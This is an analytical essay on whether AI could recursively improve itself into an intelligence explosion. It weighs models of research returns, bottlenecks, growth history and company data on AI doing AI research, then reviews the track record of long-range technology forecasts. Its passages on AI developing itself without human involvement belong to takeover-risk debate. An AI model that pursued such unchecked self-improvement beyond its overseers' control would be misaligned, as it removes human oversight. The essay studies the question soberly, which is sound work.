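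### A link from the end to the start

In late November 2008, Yudkowsky defined recursion as a new link from the end of a chain of improvement to its start. Suppose a smith makes better steel, a toolmaker uses the steel to cut finer gears, and a clockmaker uses the gears to build a more accurate clock. The chain stops there, because the clock doesn't help the smith. If the smith starts using the clock to time his furnace, the end of the chain improves its start, and the next steel may be better. Yudkowsky's own example was an AI that gets better at programming and then rewrites the program that does its programming.

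Yudkowsky had raised the idea on 16 November, in a discussion with Hanson below Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs or changes how it is built. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's tools made his designers' work easier but didn't change their brains.

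Hanson wasn't sure he understood, and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human tool teams do. His own UberTool was a loop of this kind. He thought tools could improve one another very quickly for a while, but that such bursts usually end soon.

In reply to Yudkowsky's definition, he argued that the economy is already full of feedback loops. A larger population has more inventors, whose inventions support a larger population. Better transport enlarges markets, and larger markets fund better transport. Cheap information helps people find cheaper ways to handle information. None of these loops has caused explosive growth.

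Hanson's examples show that a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee explosive growth, but they don't show that every loop is weak. People often blur this distinction when they talk about "recursive self-improvement". In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own development, and in that sense it has already happened. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops itself without human involvement.

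### How strong the loop has to be

A simple model shows what separates a weak loop from a strong one. It has two rules:

capability = (total research done so far)^r

research done per month ∝ capability

Capability here means how much research a system can do in a month, and r is the return on research. To double capability, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. But the researcher is now twice as capable and gets through it twice as fast, so each doubling takes

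2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a doubling that takes 12 months, or very nearly that in the last column.

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 2, but people still do a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12.5 months |
| 2nd | 24 | 12 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 48 | 12 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| 4th | 96 | 12 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
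| 5th | 192 | 12 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 6th | 384 | 12 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| 7th | 768 | 12 | 1.5 | 14.9 |

When r is 0.5, capability rises in a straight line. Every gain still goes back into research, but the work gets harder faster than the researcher improves. Many of the loops in Hanson's economy could be like this. When r is 1, capability grows exponentially. When r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and any number of doublings fits within about 41 months, so something outside the model has to stop the growth before then.

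The last column shows that a small bottleneck can end the acceleration. It assumes that people do a tenth of the research at the start, that every discovery needs their part, and that they never get faster. By the weak-link formula, research can then never exceed ten times its initial speed. The doublings get shorter up to the fourth and then start to lengthen. Eventually each takes about 41 percent longer than the one before, even though r is still 2. Someone who saw only the first three doublings would have good evidence of acceleration but would be wrong to expect it to continue.

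A fixed supply of computing power can also limit how much improvement speeds up further improvement. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company has a limited number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models. If every idea takes the same amount of computing to test, a million extra researchers will mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Better researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose better ones, but nobody knows how many fewer. Whitfill and a colleague tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

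The loop may also improve only some of the parts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already uses the chip at 50 percent efficiency, an AI can at most double its speed. Progress might then come in what they call a growth spurt, which ends when the easy part nears its maximum and the hard part limits further progress.

### Ideas that get harder to find

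In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth is too slow for that, since an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a definite date, as in the r = 2 column. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

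Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

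His main example comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteen-fold. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by the same factor.

These figures imply a high r, even though research productivity fell. Over those 43 years, the chips went through about 21 doublings and research effort just over four. When both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates, so here it is about 5. Each doubling of the chips took only about 14 percent more research than the last. If researchers' ability had doubled every time the chips did, the gain would have far exceeded the extra research needed. Falling research productivity rules out an explosion only if it falls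 faster than the researchers improve.

Thorstad has the stronger argument on this point, because the researchers' ability did not double each time the number of transistors on a chip did. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but almost no one thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If each doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount to a machine's research ability, the feedback loop weakens over time and does not produce an explosion.

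But whether a gain is linear depends on the units. In chess, each extra hundred rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about the same factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. The only measure that matters for the feedback loop is how much research a machine gets done, and the studies of chess and weather didn't measure that.

Thorstad also examines the arguments in favour. Bostrom thought that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every eighteen months, in which case a more intelligent designer would obviously speed up progress. Bloom's figures show that the effort was growing all along. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than most people,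 helped produce the computer, while most people would have produced nothing like it. Riley Harris explains in a summary of Thorstad's paper that this evidence is too weak, because it suggests only that the proportion held at one point, whereas an explosion needs it to hold at every point as intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude. Chalmers infers a global effect from a local one, much as in the forecasts at the beginning of this subject.

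One reader of Harris's summary pointed out that standard growth models already assume strong diminishing returns to research, and still give hyperbolic growth if AI can do most kinds of work and people can turn output into more AI workers. Another thought the argument from bottlenecks was too broad, because it would also have ruled out superhuman chess programs. A third said that a company short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less.

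The first reply is the best of these because it is compatible with everything Thorstad says about fishing and specifies the condition under which his point doesn't matter. A defender of the paper answered that diminishing returns were meant only to put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. That seems fair, but in saying so, the defender concedes that the question has to be settled by measurement. The reply about data is weaker, because one input can usually replace another only up to a point.

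### Eras of growth or a single curve

Economic history could offer a direct test, since people have been improving their own means of improvement for thousands of years, but the record has been read in two ways. Hanson sees a few eras of steady exponential growth, with abrupt switches between them. David Roodman, in a 2020 model for the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In this model, growth has been speeding up all along, and the farming and industrial revolutions are parts of that curve.

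If Hanson is right, a forecaster can't use the growth rate during an era to predict when the next switch will come, and has to look for the cause of the switch. Acceleration is normal in Roodman's view, so a forecaster who accepts it has to explain why growth has been steady since 1950. That steadiness fits easily with Hanson's eras, but if growth normally follows a smooth accelerating curve, it must be either an unusually long run of bad luck or a sign that whatever drove the acceleration has broken down.

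The data can't show whether growth sped up steadily or in jumps, because nobody measured world output before modern times. For most of the period, historians estimate the population from scattered evidence and multiply it by an assumed income not far above subsistence. The early part of the curve is therefore mostly a population estimate, with a point every few hundred or thousand years. Growth could have jumped many times between those points without showing up on a smooth line drawn through them, and an apparent jump could come from a bad guess. Ben Garfinkel has argued that without the least reliable estimates, there is little evidence that growth sped up steadily before the Industrial Revolution.

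In the comments under Harris's summary, the same dispute was partly about wording. One reader wrote that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. The paper's defender called this deeply misleading, because moving from one constant growth rate to a higher one is not the same as accelerating throughout. Another reader replied that this sounded very much like growth accelerating over time. Both sides agree that growth has changed permanently, but they differ on whether it did so gradually enough for someone at the time to see the next change coming.

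Population growth is the clearest case of a feedback loop that was strong and then broke. For a long time, better farming fed more people, and more people made more inventions. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026. But as families became richer, they had fewer children, so output kept rising without the extra output leading to more people. The United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

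Hanson was right that the population loop didn't explode, but for a while it came closer than his reply suggests, and it failed at only one link. That link might work again with AI, because a company that earns more money can buy more chips and run more AI workers on them, without the twenty years it takes to raise a human worker. Whether this restores the old acceleration depends on how much of the work they can do.

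### Once round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the current strength of the AI loop, which they divide into three links. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, a more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each link by how many percent the effect changes when the cause changes by one percent, then multiply the three numbers together. If the product is above one, progress accelerates even if the number of people and chips stays fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is below one, progress slows unless the number of people and chips keeps growing.

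Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so 15 percent more research effort yields about 15 percent more efficiency. In Epoch's data, that gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about one point. Improvement therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by about 15 percent. If it raises effort by less, each gain in capability leads to a smaller one.

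Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold over the same range would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely too high, partly because the engineers were judging their own productivity.

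The gap between 9 percent and the 15 percent threshold offers limited reassurance, because both figures are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which the loop would already exceed. A METR survey of technical workers, however, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is about 4 percent a point, below both thresholds. The 9 percent figure is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8, the recent figure would be about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

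An acceleration in AI research could also stay local. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. A company's AI could improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, but only slowly at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow gains might lead to broad ones later, for example if the AI finds a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

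Better models also lead to further improvement by bringing in revenue, which pays for more chips, experiments and data. This loop is slower because it requires building chips and power stations, and Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calculation. They also give reasons why it could stall, including local opposition, which they report led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

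### How much AI research AI does

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction.

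These figures are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The company did not find full autonomy (AL5) in any area it measured. At that level, an AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

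Claude's share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because somebody has to check its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic, the same weak link as at the software company in the study by He and colleagues.

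OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies presumably spend this money because they think it helps, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure progress. In the semiconductor industry, research spending rose enormously while the pace of progress stayed the same.

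Tests on single tasks give the largest numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude made one piece of training code run 52 times as fast. That figure is also self-reported, and it depends heavily on how wasteful the original code was. Removing all the waste from a program makes it fifty times as fast if 98 percent of its running time was wasted, but only twice as fast if half was.

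METR ran an outside test on code with much less waste in it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and its human contributors had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each one percent gain took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the full 33-fold gain represents about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. METR then gave six AI models a recent record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. They made only small contributions. (The models have since been overtaken, so the result may not hold for the newest ones.)

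These results fit the model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick the low-hanging apples from a tree. The robot fills baskets quickly on a fresh tree but finds little on one that people have already picked over. A forecaster who multiplies the harvest from the fresh tree by the number of trees will therefore overestimate the total. But if each new robot can reach higher than the last, the apples within reach may not run out, so the test to repeat with each new model is the one on algorithms that people have already worked to improve.

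If AI were already speeding up its own development by a large factor, overall progress should be noticeably faster. So far there is no clear sign of this. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is self-reported, though a company that wanted to impress investors would have had some reason to find the opposite. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read the results on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index, an outside measure, has kept the same pace since 2024.

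The steady pace and the growing share of automated work can both be real. Developing and testing a model takes months, so models released by September benefited little from Claude's work in August. Research may also be getting harder about as fast as AI is making it easier, in which case the index would have slowed down without AI's help. *From Grind to Grasp*, a paper of October 2026, argues that progress can accelerate even while each further improvement takes more work, if the amount of work done in a given period grows fast enough. It also proposes a stricter test of recursion. A system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. None of the companies' figures measures that, and neither a share of tasks nor spending on computing is a substitute.

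### If AI did all of it

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, joined OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others in asking what would happen if AI took over all AI research. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that this would add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models, because a company can copy an AI and run the copies in parallel. They cite preliminary evidence that the resulting feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate.

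That evidence includes estimates of r. Dong (董), in the Chinese news article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the paper uses historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9. According to the paper, if AI did all the research and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

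This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the return on research is about 1, because they mainly studied a loop in which people still do much of the work. That loop is weak largely because a better model adds only a limited amount to research effort. With full automation, it would add much more. It is therefore consistent to think that the loop is not self-sustaining now and that it might become so, which is roughly what the companies' own figures suggest.

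The authors regard an intelligence explosion as uncertain. InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) relays their warning that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. It also notes that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity. These signatories know the work better than outsiders do, but the paper also relies on their employers' figures for how much of that work AI now does.

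Progress would speed up much more slowly with r at 1.2, the low end of the range, than at 1.9, the high end. In the simple model, with r at 1.9, each doubling of capability takes about 0.72 times as long as the last, so progress is ten times as fast after seven doublings, when capability has grown about 130-fold. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and the same speed-up takes twenty doublings, a millionfold growth in capability. Researchers estimated r from years in which people did nearly all the work and chips grew more plentiful every year. For progress to become ten times as fast at the low end, r would have to stay at 1.2 throughout that millionfold growth, with neither of those conditions in place.

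## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast that extends r over a millionfold growth in capability. But people predicted how new machines would change the world long before anyone estimated r. The dates for many of those predictions have passed, so it should be possible to count how many were right.

Muehlhauser (2019) wrote *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy, whose grants often depend on guesses about the distant future. To find out how accurate long-range forecasts have been, he looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned another study, but he could learn little from any of them.

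Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score, and the actual level was about 370. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but people disagree about what counts as a city, and the available sources gave figures for other years.

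Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half his predictions right has done well if he gave each a 50 percent chance, but very badly if he gave each 90 percent. A score also needs a baseline, since anyone can do well by predicting only obvious things. A fair test would compare the forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same year, or with a straight line through the past data, but hardly anyone collected such baselines.

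Forecasters had little reason to try hard, because even in the best-known exercises, nobody involved seems to have gone back to check the forecasts. When one method beat another, the studies weren't designed to show why. Muehlhauser also couldn't tell how closely the old exercises resembled his foundation's forecasts, which concerned different questions and often came from people with some training in probability. He knew of no study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems.

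Most of the evidence on long-range forecasts consists of hit rates, and a hit rate by itself is of little use in judging whether the forecasts are good or bad.

### A hundred technologies for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

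For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities score the list of forecasts from *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Each judge rated every item from 1 ("Bingo"), for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent of the items had an average score of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate. The best-rated items included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, later scored the list and judged that 49 percent of the items had clearly happened and another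 25 percent were close.

Someone who said "no" to all 100 items would have missed the computer but still been right about 55 percent of the time, which gives some idea of how hard the list was.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list of one hundred innovations. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have put the first hundred above 83 percent. Such confidence is hard to believe, and Muehlhauser considered a softer reading, but the rating of the second list counts against it. Untrained people do better than Kahn and Wiener did on general-knowledge quizzes, where they are right about 70 to 80 percent of the time when they claim to be 90 percent sure.

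Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields. The judges rated about 80 percent of those in computers and communication as correct, but 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already under way in computing in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trends going.

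He advises looking for sustained trends of this kind, but other fields had them too. The economist John Kay observes that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where this projection would have been too low. So the trends in computing made good forecasts possible because they continued, but a forecaster in 1967 still had to work out which trends would continue.

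Even the successful forecasts were mostly predictions that a technology would exist or that people would use it. Businesses everywhere adopted computers, but world output grew no faster afterwards than in the 1960s.

### Three scores from the same votes

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics asked how well earlier thinkers had done at long-range forecasting. Karnofsky answered in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* with a study he had commissioned from a small firm, Arb Research. Arb scored the predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Karnofsky chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

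Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and scored hundreds of predictions. Of those that looked at least thirty years ahead and had a clear result, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned trip, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky thought this was good enough to justify taking today's more careful forecasts about AI seriously.

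Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, judged forecasters much more harshly. He scored the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were definite enough to score. Patrick Dixon got 10 percent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent.

Part of the gap arises because Luu and Karnofsky scored different people. Most of Luu's futurists were promoting a vision of a transformed world, while many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be slower or duller than people hoped. Luu also counts near misses as wrong, whereas Karnofsky's percentages exclude near misses and ambiguous cases. Counting all of those cases as wrong would lower Asimov's score only to 35 percent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28.

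The definition of a prediction probably matters more. Arb gave credit for a passage saying that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity, and for another saying that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu wouldn't have scored the first, because it couldn't have turned out false, and he also excluded predictions that an existing trend would grow somewhat. Both kinds are easy to get right, so including them raises the score.

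Kurzweil is the only person both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and his accuracy rate depends heavily on how his predictions are graded. An admirer put it at 86 percent, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu checked that list and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct.

Volunteers separately rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019 as "true", "weakly true", "weakly false" or "false", or gave no clear verdict. Karnofsky combined the weak ratings with the strong ones and found that false outnumbered true by almost three to one, so about a quarter of the ratings on either side were true. Plain "true" ratings made up 12 percent of all ratings. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105, or 3 percent, rounded to "true".

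All three figures come from the same votes. Luu is right that adding up individual ratings is a poor method, because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. But his own method is strict. If six people rate a prediction "true" and a seventh rates it "false", the average no longer rounds to "true".

A reader commenting on Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong objected that Arb had marked Heinlein right for predicting that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb changed the verdict to "ambiguous", and the reader said he would call it a miss. Another reader suspected that the choice of writers favoured good forecasters, since science fiction with a ridiculous picture of the future is less likely to become a classic.

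The argument over percentages probably can't be settled, and Luu's remarks on which predictions came true are more useful. Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that cochlear implants would be in wide use and that the economy wouldn't collapse. His bold predictions, which came from a theory that technological progress keeps accelerating, mostly failed. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029. Even if the generous score is right, it gives little support for the inference that faster chips will transform people's lives.

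Luu thinks that good forecasters know their subject in depth. His examples are Steve Yegge, a software engineer who got about half of nine predictions right, and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, who foresaw much of how the internet would develop. But Luu admits that he picked them from memory because they had done well. Steve Ballmer had equally good information when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

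*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Knowing how a machine works may help someone predict what it will do next year, but it doesn't help much in understanding the people who will use it.

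### What, when and with what effect

A single hit rate combines several kinds of claim. A forecaster can be right that a technology will be feasible but wrong about when, and about how people will use it.

*Futurism's Track Record* gives the impressions of someone who had read many old predictions, rather than a count. Futurists were usually far better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, but they were often too optimistic about dates. Like everyone else, they showed little ability to predict long-term social effects or which working inventions would sell. Wise had already counted how often predictions were right, and found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

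Arb's figures are consistent with this. Arb separately recorded the predictions that were only about what technology would be able to do, so subtracting those from the total leaves the predictions about technology's effects on the economy and culture.

| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 |
| Clarke | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 |
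| Heinlein | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 |
| All three | 51% of 216 | 35% of 173 |

The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the predictions about effects may have been bolder. Still, all three writers did worse on effects. They thought about technology for a living and were predicting at least thirty years ahead.

In Luu's account, Dixon's telephone forecasts were roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper, but wrong about how people and companies would respond. Dixon inferred that people would have many lines in one house, even though he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread faster than they did. He also thought calls would become so cheap that companies would stop keeping track of them, which was never likely because recording who called whom takes very little data compared with carrying the call.

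A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* gave the airship as an example of failed forecasting. People first proposed airships in the seventeenth century and built them in numbers just before the First World War. In between, many authors predicted how airships would change the world, and nearly all were wrong. Airships turned out to be bad at capturing cities, sinking navies and carrying paratroops, for reasons such as drag and frame strength that nobody could have worked out from the idea of a flying ship.

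The record on dates falls somewhere in between. Karnofsky notes that about half of the clear verdicts on Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were favourable, compared with about a quarter for his predictions for 2019. Some readers believe that many of the failed 2009 predictions had come true by 2019, which would make him early rather than simply wrong. A forecast that is ten years early is still right about the gadget, but it may be no more useful than a wrong one to an investor or a government deciding when to prepare.

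An invention's effect is harder to predict than the invention itself, partly because the invention has to work, people have to want it, and they have to use it in the way the forecaster imagined. Kay said automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

### Experts who said it couldn't be done

Scientists and inventors, as well as futurists, have made confident forecasts that proved wrong. According to a much-repeated quotation, Albert Einstein said in 1932 that there was not the slightest indication that anyone would ever obtain nuclear energy. The next year Ernest Rutherford, whose work had helped explain the structure of the atom, called the idea "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago by the end of 1942. In 1957 Lee De Forest, a pioneer of radio, said that nobody would ever reach the Moon, whatever science achieved, but astronauts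 landed there twelve years later.

People worried about AI often cite such cases to argue that something an expert calls impossible or very distant may be only a few years away. An obvious objection is that these are a few quotations from the whole history of technology, remembered because they were wrong. Nobody collects correct forecasts, such as those of engineers who said in 1967 that there would be no undersea colonies by 2000.

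Defenders of the examples answer that a few cases can teach a lot, which is true if the cases are chosen at random. Someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns roughly what to expect by weighing one taken at random from the packet. If somebody has picked out the heaviest one for him, he learns only that jelly babies can be that heavy. Similarly, the nuclear quotations show that a leading expert can deny a technology that is about ten years away. They don't show how often this happens, so we can't use them to decide how much to discount the next denial.

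Wise's count is better for that purpose. He found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change.

Luu also looked informally at well-known pessimists and found that they had done no better than the optimists, and had made the same mistakes in the opposite direction. Paul Ehrlich, for example, opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Luu recounts that when this didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and later denied that he had ever made predictions.

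### The 2008 debate, fifteen years later

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about events that neither could date, but they also made side predictions, several of which could be checked by 2023. Few of the predictions came with dates or probabilities, so the fairest way to score them is to ask whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky was more accurate than Hanson about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson thought it was promising and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky said almost all of that knowledge was bogus because the program arranged words without any grasp of what they referred to. The language models of 2023 had learned from ordinary text and did not need Cyc. Yudkowsky also thought AI would arrive before software copies of human brains. That looks right so far, but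 he deserves only modest credit because both men had allowed for such a wide range of dates.

Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. New technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and settle on the few that work. He expected AI to do the same, and developers to then share their improvements. Yudkowsky expected the designs to stay so different that an improvement to one system would be hard to transfer to another. By 2023 most leading systems used versions of a single design, the transformer, and improvements to it could help with language, images and speech. This bears on their main dispute because an advance that others can easily copy is less likely to stay with one developer.

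Some readers think this gives Hanson too much credit. Companies still mostly trained new systems from scratch, and merging two trained models worked well only if both had started from the same model. The methods had spread very easily, but what the systems had learned was harder to pass on.

Hanson was also closer than Yudkowsky on computing power. He said in 2011 that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky thought good algorithms mattered far more, and guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996. From 2012, progress depended heavily on using more computing power, and the amount used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months for years.

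Yudkowsky's defenders reply that people in 2008 might have got a long way with the machines they had if someone had sent them the research papers of the 2010s. They may be right. His guess was about what is possible for someone who already knows the right algorithm, and nothing that happened by 2023 could have refuted it. But anyone who had used it to predict how AI laboratories would spend their money would have been badly wrong.

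Other questions are harder to score. Hanson thought a capable AI would need much of the knowledge people have built up, while Yudkowsky thought the right design could do without most of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as strong evidence for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to be capable of this. GPT-4 later learned from a large share of everything people have written. Each man can cite a famous system in his favor because neither said beforehand which kind would count as evidence.

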